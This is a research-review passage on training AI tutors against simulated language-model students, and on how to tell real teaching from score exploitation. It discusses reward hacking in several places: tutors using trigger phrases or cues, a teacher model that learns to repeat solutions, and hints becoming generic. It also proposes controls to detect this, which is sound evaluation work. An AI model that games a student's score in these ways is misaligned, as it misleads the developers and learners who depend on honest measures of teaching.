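### Phrases that raise accuracy on any problem

A phrase can help a model solve a problem even if, unlike the name "Vieta", it doesn't refer to the problem at all. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) placed "Let's think step by step" at the start of an early GPT-3 model's answers, and its accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase leads the model to write out its working before it answers. A pupil who doesn't know how to solve the problems would gain far less from hearing it.

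Small changes in wording had large effects. "First," gave 77.3%, while "Let's think" gave 57.5%. Meaning also mattered, since "Abrakadabra!" and two other irrelevant phrases gave between 13.1% and 17.5%, no better than adding nothing.

Later work weakened the evidence that a phrase's effect depends on its meaning. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted words from prompts and kept the deletions that improved accuracy. Cutting a longer version of the step-by-step phrase down to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised the GPT-3 model's accuracy on the same arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

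The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, which studied models not yet trained as chat assistants. Making the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. In part of the model's training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay".

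To test whether the training data caused the effect, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of it and retrained the model on those tokens. With "Chicken" as the opening word, accuracy was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data. With "Okay" as the opening word, accuracy after training on the edited data was 38.3%. An arbitrary word can therefore trigger reasoning in a model if the training data pairs that word with reasoning.

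A tutor can't write the opening of the student's test answer, but it can write text that the student reads beforehand. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also tested phrases placed before the answer, after replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Adding "Think duck duck goose" to the prompt raised the edited model's accuracy from 6% to 17%, about the same as the 15% it reached with "Think step by step".

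Such phrases may help a tutor less with the student models now in use. Reinforcement learning raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B would produce the "Okay" opening without a cue from 0.14 to 0.65, so a tutor would add less by supplying it. None of these experiments used the student model from TutorRL and EDUARDO, so they don't show how much a tutor could raise its score through wording alone.

### A tutor as a trained prompt writer

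The tutor's turns are part of a frozen student's prompt, so training the tutor on the post-test score trains it to write prompts. The training favours whatever text makes the student's output score well. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens for a frozen model that classified text, for example as positive or negative reviews. The five-token prompts beat hand-written ones on every dataset in their main comparison. Many were ungrammatical gibberish, yet they also worked well on other models.

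Deng and colleagues also foresaw a form of reward hacking. If the reward were only the probability of the correct category, the network might find a prompt that pushed the model towards one category regardless of the text. They added a large bonus for correct classifications to discourage this.

A tutor has less freedom than Deng and colleagues' network because it starts as a fluent chat model and a judge may reject garbled text. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that such a model can learn to write useful advice. They used GRPO to train small models to advise a frozen model, which they also call the student. The advice was vague at first but became clear and specific with training. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the student scored 33.2 with an untrained advisor and 45.8 with a trained one, compared with 51.6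 for a human expert.

Asawa and colleagues chose tasks for which the student lacked knowledge, so the advisor could get its reward by supplying some. A model that simulates a school pupil, however, usually has the relevant knowledge already, so a tutor might get as much reward for cues as for explanations. Nobody has compared the two in training.

The advice also helped models that were not used in training. An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 cases. Asawa and colleagues take such transfer as a sign that the advice is interpretable, but this is weak evidence because the gibberish prompts in *RLPrompt* transferred too. The same caution applies to *PEARL*, whose trained tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than its base model with each of three simulated students. The tutor had not adapted to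 just one simulator, but all three could share a weakness that people lack.

### Explanations that inform a model more than a person

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares models and people as readers of explanations. In their set-up, one model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the question and the explanation and predicts the first model's answer. The explanation may help by giving a reason, or it may just give the answer away, which Hase and colleagues call label leakage.

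The test for leakage is to show the simulator the explanation without the question. If the simulator still predicts the answer, the explanation counts as leaking. The adjusted score is the average of the accuracy gain from leaking explanations and the gain from non-leaking ones. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The overall gain is 15 points, but the adjusted score is (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5.

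An explanation can leak the answer without being bad. On a set of common-sense questions, about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer, as estimated with the simulator. The leakage check would also miss the Vieta cue, because nobody can get 43 from Vieta's name without seeing the equation.

Three members of the team then did the simulator's task by hand on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the model's (0.53), but their results on whether an explanation helped correlated only weakly (0.29). People were better at predicting human answers and the model was better at predicting model answers, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points. Some of this gap may exist because the simulator had trained on the task and the people had not. Even so, the results show that a model's improvement after reading an explanation is a poor predictor of a person's.

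Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, and penalized leakage. In one case, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86% to 75%. But only one of four adjusted scores improved significantly with the more stable of their two training methods. Hase and colleagues warn that such training may widen the gap between what models and people get from an explanation.

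### Has a trained tutor done this?

No published experiment appears to show a trained tutor raising a language-model student's score with a bare allusion or a favoured phrase. The claim that a tutor would learn to do this is an inference from the experiments above. Zeng and colleagues suspected favoured phrasings in their customer service agent but did not isolate any.

*RL-Powered Hint Generation for Adaptive Math Tutoring* (Ravindren, 2026), a student course project, reports that vague hints scored well in training. The simulated student was a knowledge-tracing formula, not a language model, so it had no mathematical knowledge that a hint could trigger. The project's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the baseline's rate of acceptable hints as 62.2%, 46.7% and 32.0% in different places.

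Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), of the company Sakana AI, provide the closest direct demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. They trained models called Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, which receive a problem with its solution and write an explanation. A student model reads the problem and the explanation, and a program records the probability the student assigns to each token of the known solution. The main part of the teacher's reward is the average logarithm of these probabilities, plus a small weighted term for the least likely token. If an explanation raises the probability of every token from 0.5 to 0.9, the average logarithm rises from −0.69 to −0.11.

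A teacher could earn this reward just by repeating the solution, so Cetin and colleagues added a penalty. It grows with the difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each token of the explanation. The teacher has seen the solution, while the student has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. The penalty is meant to prevent leaps that make sense only to someone who already has the solution.

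When Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the penalty, it learned to repeat the solution. They then fine-tuned new student models on each teacher's explanations and tested them on three sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Student model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.2% |
| Taught with the full reward | 49.5% |
| Taught without the penalty | 34.1% |

The teacher trained without the penalty learned to raise the likelihood of the solution, but its explanations made new students perform worse than before they were taught. This is direct evidence that a trained teacher can exploit a frozen student's score. However, the teacher did so by giving the solution away, and the new students were also models.

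The full reward better predicted how well students learned. Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' results followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89.

The penalty would probably do little to prevent cues, because it depends on how likely words are under the student model, not on whether a novice would understand them. If the model already assigns "Vieta" a fair probability given the equation, a teacher can use the word with almost no penalty.

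## How can one tell whether a trained tutor is teaching?

A higher solve rate after tutoring shows that something in the dialogue helped the student model, but not what. To find out, an experimenter can give the same student sessions that leave out some features of the tutoring. If the student does just as well without a feature, that feature did not produce the gain.

Macina and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to such a test. Their untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor sent mostly empty messages, yet the student still gained 0.10 on the new problem, compared with 0.25 after the tutor was trained. Some messages had content, so this was not a clean no-tutor session, but the result suggests that a good part of the 0.25 gain needed very little tutoring.

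### Splitting a gain into parts

In a constructed example, a frozen student solves 30% of a set of problems before tutoring and 62% after a session with a trained tutor. The experimenter then replaces the tutor with three controls:

- In a retry, the student rereads its own first attempt and tries again, with no tutor.
- A sham tutor talks for as many turns as the real one but says nothing useful ("Good effort. What could you try next?").
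- A mismatched hint explains a misconception that the student does not have, as in the experiment by Do and colleagues.

| Condition | Solve rate | Increase | What the increase reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tutoring | 0.30 | | |
| Retry | 0.41 | 0.11 | A second try with the first one in view |
| Sham tutor | 0.50 | 0.09 | More turns and prompts to keep working |
| Mismatched hint | 0.57 | 0.07 | Mathematical content, whether or not it fits |
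| Trained tutor | 0.62 | 0.05 | The hint being right |

Only 0.05 of the 0.32 gain, or about 16%, depends on the hint being right. A tutor could get the other 84% without working out what the student had misunderstood.

The other 0.27 isn't necessarily an artifact of the simulator, because real pupils also catch mistakes on a second try. Prompts to keep explaining may help them too. Macina and colleagues cite research in which asking learners to explain things to themselves improved their understanding. Someone would have to run the retry and the sham tutor with real pupils to learn how much of each increase is specific to the model.

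The retry and the sham tutor can also fail to account for a subtle kind of help. A tutor that objects only to wrong answers tells the student which answers are wrong. On a question with four options, ruling out one raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3. A sham tutor that responds the same way to right and wrong answers doesn't give this information, so the next increase in the table would include the information's effect. A second sham tutor that only says, truthfully, whether each answer is right would measure that effect separately.

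Mismatched hints are difficult to write. One that confuses the student makes the right hint look better, while one that happens to touch on the correct method makes the right hint look worse. If a different model writes the mismatched hints, the student may also respond to that model's style. One solution is to have the trained tutor write both hints, but show it a made-up mistake instead of the student's real one when it writes the mismatched hint.

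### How many attempts does the comparison need?

Small differences between conditions are easy to mistake for chance. The usual formula for the number of attempts needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two solve rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For the mismatched hint and the trained tutor, this gives

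n = 7.84 × (0.2451 + 0.2356) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,500

Detecting the full gain from 0.30 to 0.62 would take only about 35 attempts per condition. An experiment large enough to show that a tutor raises the score can therefore be far too small to show that its hints matter.

The 1,500 attempts must also be independent. Macina and colleagues sample 16 attempts after each dialogue, but all 16 follow the same text and tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they carry as much information as 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 independent attempts, so each condition needs about 375 dialogues. If the correlation is 0.5, each condition needs about 800. Macina and colleagues' 494 test problems, with one dialogue each, would be enough for a correlation of 0.2 but not 0.5. Using the same problems in every condition reduces the number of dialogues needed, because a hard problem then lowers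 all the solve rates.

### Catching cues and favoured phrases

A tutor may have found wording that improves the student's work on any problem, as "Let's think step by step" did for an early GPT-3 model. To check for this, the experimenter can place a finished dialogue about one problem before an unrelated test problem. Nothing in a conversation about train timetables should help with a quadratic equation. If the trained tutor's dialogues help more than the untrained tutor's on these unrelated problems, training has probably taught the tutor something that works on any problem.

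That something could be a phrase that only a model responds to, or a habit worth teaching, such as checking an answer by substituting it back into the equation. Reading the dialogues may show which it is. The transplant can't detect a cue tied to one problem, such as the name "Vieta" given without explanation, because the cue doesn't carry over to another problem.

Experimenters can guard against problem-specific cues by using invented material, because a tutor can't cue knowledge that the student model never had. Suppose they make up an operation, a ◊ b = 3a − b, and give the rule only to the tutor. Before the lesson, the student could get 7 ◊ 4 right only by luck. If it answers 17 afterward, the rule must have come from the tutor. For a stricter check, a second tutor can teach another student a different rule, a ◊ b = a + 3b, which makes the answer 19. If each student gives the answer that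 fits its lesson, the students are using what their tutors said.

This test has a different weakness, which is that it rewards telling. The student cannot discover an arbitrary rule, so the tutor has to state it. A language model can also apply a new rule as soon as it reads it, while a child may need practice. Success therefore shows that the tutor can pass on information clearly, but not that it can guide a learner or correct a misconception. None of the tutor-training projects described so far reports a test of this kind.

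### Simulated students with known errors

*TutorTest* (2025) compares tutoring strategies using simulated students instead of people. It gives a student a particular error in thinking, lets the tutor talk to it, and scores the strategy by how well the student overcomes the error. It needs only a few examples from a tutoring dataset, with no fine-tuning of a student model. In experiments on mathematics and language learning, it identified the better strategy 97% more often than baseline methods did, in less than 1% of the time that human studies take.

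The 97% is a relative improvement over a baseline, so TutorTest's accuracy depends on the baseline's accuracy. If the baseline picked the better strategy 50% of the time, TutorTest would pick it 98.5% of the time, but with a 40% baseline that would fall to about 79%.

A comparison of two tutoring strategies can show which one scores higher without showing whether either gives useful help. If the simulated student corrects its error after any objection, both strategies will score well, and the winner may be ahead for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Including a sham tutor in the comparison would show how many points a tutor can get without helping.

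Another approach is to check each change in what the student knows. *AdaTutor* (2026) gives its simulated students explicit lists of gaps and misconceptions, then checks whether their replies follow those lists and whether the tutor's feedback supports each change. A student that drops a misconception after an irrelevant remark would fail this check, even if its test score looked normal. However, a plausible but irrelevant explanation could pass if the check wrongly counts it as support.

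### Trying another student model

A tutor that has learned the quirks of one student model should do worse with a different one, but the comparison has to account for the new student's ability. A model that already solves 90% of the problems has little room to improve, so one can't conclude much about the tutor from a small gain. The experimenter should choose problems on which both students start at about the same solve rate, and also run the untrained tutor with both students.

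The tutor in *PEARL* scored higher than its base model with each of three simulated students. But the scores measured the quality of the tutoring, not whether the students could solve problems afterwards. They also seem to come from the same reward model used in training, because the figures for PEARL's own simulator (79.6 before training and 92.9 after) match that model's scores in another of the paper's experiments.

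Adak and colleagues list "simulator–judge circularity" among the hazards of simulated students and warn that a checking model can share biases with the simulator or the reward model. Switching to a new simulator and a new judge may not be enough if the two are closely related. When Macina and colleagues tested their tutor on TutorMoments, Gemini 3.7 Flash played the pupil and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the tutor. Neither model took part in the training dialogues, but a preference common to Google's models could affect both.

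Student models from different companies can share a flaw. In Do and colleagues' experiment, models from both Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS family corrected themselves whatever the teacher said. A tutor that had learned to rely on this in one family would do equally well with the other. Agreement among several role-playing models is also little evidence that a tutor is teaching if none of them behaves like a student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* cites several studies in which prompting alone did not produce reliable student behaviour.

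Averaging several simulators' estimates of a tutor's gain reduces error much less when the simulators share flaws. Suppose each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging three reduces this to 0.029 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.047 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

### The robust evaluation matrix

Researchers were testing teaching policies on several student models before language-model tutors existed. In *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill addressed a problem with software that chooses a pupil's next exercise. Developers would derive the software's teaching policy from a statistical model of learning and then use the same model to estimate the policy's benefit, which tended to produce overestimates.

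Doroudi and colleagues compare teaching policies using a matrix with a row for each of several plausible student models and a column for each policy. Each cell holds the average test score that the row's model predicts for the column's policy. Suppose a new policy scores 12 out of 16 under the model it came from, but 8 and 9 under two others, while a simple policy scores 10 under all three. The new policy's advantage then depends on the original model being right, which testing under that model alone would not reveal. Doroudi and colleagues applied the method to a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, and showed that it could have identified one policy that would not help real students and another that might.

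The team later used the matrix to choose a new policy for the fractions tutor. The policy gave pupils the quickest problems first and skipped problems on skills the pupils seemed to have mastered. The student models predicted that the new policy would beat a simpler one by 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point test. In an experiment with 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the simpler one.

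All the models took the time needed for each problem from earlier data, in which pupils had usually reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. Pupils who got those problems first took much longer. The pupils in the experiment also differed from those in the earlier data. Disagreement between rows of the matrix is a good reason to distrust a policy, but agreement is weaker evidence for it because the models can all share a mistake, as they did here.

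Evaluating a tutor on records of real students can avoid the flaws that simulators share. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues used logged play to compare policies for ordering the content of an educational game. They gave more weight to sessions in which the game had happened to make the choices a new policy would make. They then tried the best policies on 2,000 real students and improved their measure of achievement in the game by 32%.

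Reweighting recorded sessions to evaluate a new policy works when the policy chooses from a short list, but works poorly for a tutor that writes its own sentences. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recorded choices, that session counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, and a few such sessions determine the result. With free text, the old tutor would almost never have written the new tutor's exact words, so the records contain almost no usable sessions.

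### Blind reading by teachers

Experienced teachers can notice things that a solve rate misses, such as a question that gives the method away. They should not know which tutor wrote which dialogue, because they may expect the newer one to be better. In PEARL's blind comparisons, teachers preferred the trained tutor to its base model 66% of the time, counting ties as half. But they preferred two general-purpose models to the trained tutor, which got 43% against GPT-5.1 and 41% against Gemini-3-Flash. In a blind test by Yang and colleagues, competitive chess players rated tutors on accuracy, quality of guidance and personalisation. The tutor trained with the team's student simulator scored higher on all three than the alternatives, including one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

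Scoring models are a poor substitute unless someone has checked them against teachers. PEARL tested how often various scoring models chose the same dialogue as teachers from each of 300 pairs. PEARL's own reward model agreed with the teachers 82% of the time. The MathTutorBench scoring model behind EDUARDO's win rates agreed 51% of the time, which is about chance level. This result doesn't invalidate those win rates, because they concern single replies and not whole dialogues.

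Teachers can also be misled if they credit the tutor with a sensible explanation that the simulated student worked out alone. It would be safer to show teachers only the student's mistake and the tutor's reply, and ask which misconception the reply addresses. Even then, they would be judging whether the teaching looks sound, which doesn't establish that anyone would learn from it.

### Warning signs during training

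Running every control at every stage of training would take a lot of resources, but some less demanding measurements can show when a closer look is needed. The most obvious warning sign is simulated gain rising while outside ratings stall or fall. As the simulated gain of EDUARDO's 27-billion-parameter tutor rose over training, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of its teaching also rose, from 4.20 to 4.50 out of 5, but the rating for factual correctness fell from 4.77 to 4.56. PEARL's tutor improved by 13.3 points on its own reward model and by 15.1 with an outside judge, so there is no sign that it had merely learned to score well on the reward model.

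Both comparisons cover only the start and end of training. Ratings at regular intervals would show when the two measures start to diverge, as they did for the customer service agent in *LOGIGEN*. If the gain grows with the first student model but shrinks with a second, that is the same kind of warning.

Hints may also become more generic. One can measure this by showing a reader one hint and four problems and asking which problem the hint belongs to. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so if accuracy drifts towards 25% during training, the tutor's hints are depending less on the problem. A low score is a reason to run the mismatched-hint control, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because a question like "Why does that step work?" suits almost any problem and is often a good one to ask.

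Sudden changes in dialogue length are also worth checking, because a score can rise alongside length without depending on it. When the PEARL team added reinforcement learning, the average dialogue grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7 and the reward model's score rose from 81.5 to 88.6. Further changes to the reward raised the score to 92.1. The team then added a penalty for extra turns, and dialogues fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The overall score rose slightly, to 92.9, so most of the extra length had added nothing to it, although the ratings for guidance and adaptive teaching dropped.

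## Can the simulated student be made harder to exploit?

A tutor has less to exploit if its simulated student reacts the way a real pupil would. Today's simulated students are a long way from that, including those trained on real pupils' conversations.

### How closely do simulated students match real pupils?

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues used about 1,900 chats between trained human tutors and middle-school pupils in the UK, recorded on the learning platform Eedi. Each chat is about one multiple-choice mathematics problem. They cut the chats off just before a pupil's turn, had a model write the next reply, and compared it with what the pupil had written.

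They scored each reply on seven measures, from 0 to 1. The table compares two ways of simulating a student. One is Llama-3.1-8B, the student model in TutorRL and EDUARDO, fine-tuned on the Eedi chats and then trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The other is GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from TutorRL's student prompt. The last column shows GPT-4.1 with an unfair advantage, a summary of how the pupil behaves in the chat it has to predict.

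| Measure | Fine-tuned Llama | Prompted GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of turn (answer, question, acknowledgement and so on) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Right or wrong, as the pupil was | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Same error, when the pupil was wrong | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Similar change in estimated knowledge | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
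| Shared wording | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of the tutor's real next message | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning helps on most measures, but no version is good at reproducing the pupil's mistakes. The four fine-tuned models matched a pupil's actual error 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 1% to 3% for the prompted models without the summary. Three people with mathematics teaching experience checked a smaller sample by hand and found similar rates (6% for the fine-tuned model and 4% for prompted GPT-4.1).

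The near-tie on correctness makes the prompted models look better than they are. They scored well by giving mostly right answers, because most of the pupils' answers were right too. But a simulated student that is nearly always right is of little use for training a tutor.

Matching the exact error is a very strict test, however. A pupil might make a different mistake on another day, and a simulated student could make realistic mistakes without predicting a particular pupil's next one. For training a tutor, it matters more that the mix of mistakes is right across many pupils, which this test doesn't measure. But other results are also discouraging. The fine-tuned student wrote an average of 2.3 words per turn, compared with 4.1 for real pupils, and all the models replied in much the same way whichever pupil they were imitating.

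More training on the same data may not fix the errors. When Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues rewarded a smaller model only for matching errors, its match rate went from 5.1% to 5.6%. They think the model produced the right error too rarely to learn from the reward.

### Training a student on real records

Yang and colleagues had more data for each learner in at least one subject. They built StudentSim for chess, English as a second language and mathematics, starting from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each subject, they trained a pooled model on data from 100 to 200 learners, using 100,000 records for chess, 7,800 for English and 23,400 for mathematics. They then trained individual copies for 60 learners in all, each on 73 to 1,000 further records.

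Replacing the pooled chess records with one player's records repeated 100 times lowered the simulator's match with that player's moves from 0.51 to 0.46, on average over three players.

They evaluate a simulator on two qualities. Behavioural fidelity is how well its unaided answers match the learner's, such as the share of chess positions in which it picks the move the player made. Guidance responsiveness is how often it answers correctly after reading a tutor's guidance about the learner's mistake.

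| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (30 players) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing (15 learners) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics (15 students) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim's large lead over GPT-5.4 in chess fidelity is partly due to a difference in their prompts. Only StudentSim's prompt listed five likely moves with probabilities from Maia2, a model trained to predict human chess moves. Yang and colleagues left the list out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that its score would reflect only its own model of the player. But Maia2 scores 0.45 by itself, so StudentSim's own contribution may be closer to 0.06 than to 0.28.

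StudentSim's fidelity score in mathematics, 0.64, is even harder to interpret. The simulator chooses among four answers, one of which the student gave. Students answered correctly in 70.6% of cases, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score higher, at 0.71. StudentSim's score is therefore no evidence that it reproduces students' mistakes.

How often StudentSim follows guidance depends heavily on how much the guidance gives away. When the guidance explained the mistake and named the best chess move, StudentSim played that move 99.6% of the time. When the guidance consisted of leading questions, it played the best move 76% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-5.4. StudentSim therefore follows indirect help better than GPT-5.4 does, but a tutor could still be almost certain of earning a reward from it by naming the move.

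### Did the better student produce a better tutor?

Yang and colleagues then trained three versions of a chess tutor, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes an image of the board as input. All three started from the same fine-tuned model. One had no reinforcement learning, one was trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one was trained with the pooled StudentSim model as the student. Eight competitive players gave the blind ratings.

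| Tutor | Responses with no misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

This is one of the few experiments to change the source of the reward and then have people judge the tutor. But the two rewards differed in more than the student. Both began with the improvement in the student's move, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) by the chess engine Stockfish:

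move score = tanh(improvement / 500)

with the improvement capped at 1,500 in either direction. The StudentSim reward multiplied this score by two further numbers between 0 and 1, which came from small classifiers that read the tutor's comment. One classifier checked whether the comment was in the Socratic style, which teaches by asking questions. The other estimated the probability of six kinds of error: a wrong square, piece or colour, an invented piece, a wrong capture and an illegal move.

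Suppose the student's new move is better by 300 centipawns, for a move score of 0.54, and the first classifier is 90% sure that the comment is Socratic. If the second classifier finds no errors, the StudentSim reward is 0.54 × 0.82 = 0.44. If its weighted error probability is 0.5, the reward drops to 0.10, although the student played the same move. With GPT-5.4 as the student, the tutor would get 0.54 in both cases. (The multiplication works backwards if the tutor's advice makes the move worse. The score is then negative, and a misdescribed board shrinks the penalty.)

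The classifiers target accuracy and personalisation, two of the three things that the players rated, so the gains in both could come mostly from the classifiers. One classifier penalises factual errors about the board. The other rewards the Socratic style, and the players rated personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching. Yang and colleagues count the classifiers as part of StudentSim's contribution because the classifiers use its internal activations, which GPT-5.4 does not expose. But the classifiers need only the tutor's comment as input, so they could have scored the comments while GPT-5.4 played the student. The paper reports neither that combination nor StudentSim without the classifiers.

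The guidance rating is a better indication of what the student itself added, because neither classifier targets it directly. On that rating, the StudentSim tutor scored only 0.23 points out of 5 higher than the GPT-5.4 tutor.

The study is also small, with 74 annotations on 30 positions. The 19-point gap in accuracy between the two trained tutors would be about three standard errors if the annotations were independent, but about two with only 30 independent ratings. The drop from 75.7% to 71.6% comes from three annotations, so it is weak evidence that training with GPT-5.4 made the tutor less accurate. Both tutors trained for only 20 steps, which gave them little time to find exploits.

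All the runs in the paper took a modest amount of computing, about 390 hours of processor time on A100 graphics cards. The trained student runs on a single card, whereas the GPT-5.4 version needs a paid call to an outside model for every comment. The need for records is a bigger obstacle, because few subjects have as many as online chess. The experiment doesn't show whether StudentSim reduced exploitation, because none of the ratings measures how often a tutor just named the best move, and there was no sham tutor for comparison.

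### Should a student follow guidance or resist it?

The responsiveness score counts only what the student does after good guidance, so a student can score high even if it corrects itself indiscriminately, a behavior that Do and colleagues measured with their Selective Flip Score.

A simulated student could in principle follow good guidance and ignore bad guidance, but these aims conflict in StudentSim because its guidance records all end with the correct answer. The model therefore has no examples in which it should keep its mistake.

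A small amount of guidance data can change how the simulated student reacts. A chess simulator trained without guidance records found the correct move after guidance 17% of the time. When guidance records made up 2.5% of the training mix, it did so 83% of the time. Its fidelity was 0.49 in both cases, so a developer who checked only whether the simulator played like a real person would not notice the difference.

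A simulated student can also be too responsive. If real students corrected themselves after half of all good Socratic questions, a simulated student that did so 88% of the time, as StudentSim does in mathematics, would make such questions look far more effective than they are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that whether a simulated student responds to guidance as a real one would is a separate question, which would take controlled studies to answer.

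The Eedi chats offer a partial solution because they record what pupils wrote after a tutor's message, including when they stayed confused. A simulator trained on those replies can learn to reproduce cases where help fails. But trained human tutors wrote the messages, so the chats probably contain few examples of the irrelevant or empty feedback that an AI tutor might try during training. Developers would have to add such examples, ideally with real pupils' reactions to them.

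*AdaTutor* separates the simulated student's answer from its knowledge. The student may repeat an answer that the tutor has revealed, but this does not count as learning the method. In a test on 40 pairs of a problem and a student profile, the student's recorded knowledge changed only after feedback that addressed its actual difficulty. It did not change after a request to try again, irrelevant information or a wrong diagnosis. After the tutor revealed the answer, the student could repeat it, but when it had to work from its unchanged knowledge without seeing the answer, it answered 3 of 40 correctly (7.5%).

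A student would have to behave this way for handovers to earn no reward. But the test covered only 40 cases and applied one piece of feedback at a time, while a tutor in training can try thousands of phrasings over many turns.

### Keeping knowledge separate from replies

*PEARL* also separates what the student knows from what it says, and it does train a tutor against the simulated student. A language model breaks each problem into the pieces of knowledge needed to solve it, and fixed rules link each piece to its prerequisites. The simulated student starts with only some of these pieces mastered and has a profile of five traits, such as perseverance and attention. At each turn, the program updates the record of what the student has mastered and predicts what the student will do next, which may be to attempt a step, ask for help or wander off topic. The language model then writes a reply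 to match.

The simulated student runs entirely on prompts, so it requires no records of real pupils and no fine-tuning. But the model has to plan, write and check each reply, which takes extra computation.

The separation makes the student easier to inspect, but the underlying model can still solve the problem. The step that updates the record is also a new weak point. If it marks a skill as learned after any plausible explanation, a tutor can exploit the update instead of the reply.

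There is limited evidence that PEARL's student is more realistic than older simulators. Human experts tried to pick out a real pupil's reply shown next to a simulated one. They were right 61.8% of the time with PEARL's student and 63.3% and 65.3% of the time with two older simulators. Guessing would give 50%. The test used 1,000 Eedi conversations. If experts made one judgment per conversation, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, so PEARL's lead could easily be chance.

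The student also shows few of the difficulties a tutor is supposed to diagnose. In 500 dialogues, a judge model found misconceptions in 1.7% of the student's turns and wrong attempts in 4.5%. The older simulators were no better, so a tutor trained with any of them gets little practice at correcting misconceptions.

PEARL isolates the student's effect on the tutor by fine-tuning the same tutor on example dialogues collected with either an older simulator or its own. The average teaching score, as rated by PEARL's reward model, was 79.4 with the older simulator and 81.5 with its own. These scores were measured before reinforcement learning, and every reinforcement-learning run in the comparison used the new student, so they don't show whether the separation made the student harder to exploit. Because PEARL's reward comes from a judge and not a post-test, a tutor would have to exploit the student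 by drawing out replies that make the dialogue look good.

### Training against several students

In robotics, engineers often vary the simulator during training so that the robot can't rely on the quirks of one version. For example, they vary friction and visual appearance (*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 2026). A tutor could similarly train with several student models.

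Suppose a certain phrase raises student A's solve rate by 0.4 but does nothing for students B and C, while a good hint raises all three by 0.2. A tutor trained only with A would learn to use the phrase. Training with all three would favor the hint, which has an average gain of 0.2, compared with about 0.13 for the phrase.

This works only if the tutor treats the students alike. Language models have recognisable styles, so the tutor could learn to identify the student from its replies, then use the phrase with student A and the hint with the others, for an average of 0.27. GRPO would encourage this if each group of dialogues used a single student, because it would then compare the phrase with the hint only among dialogues with the same student.

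One remedy would be to have all three models read the same finished dialogue and take the post-test, then reward the tutor for the lowest of the three gains. The reward would be zero for the phrase and 0.2 for the hint. This requires three sets of test answers for each dialogue but no extra dialogues. It would not help against a flaw that all three models share.

Research on other dialogue systems shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) compared a rule-based simulated user with a neural network trained on real conversations. Systems trained with the rule-based user succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with that user, but in only 45.5% with the neural one. Systems trained with the neural user succeeded in 96.6% of dialogues with that user and 94.0% with the rule-based one.

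The more realistic user was clearly better for training, but it did not prevent over-specialisation. The systems trained with it scored 97.3% with the rule-based user after 1,000 training dialogues and 94.0% after 4,000. The score fell in all five training runs.

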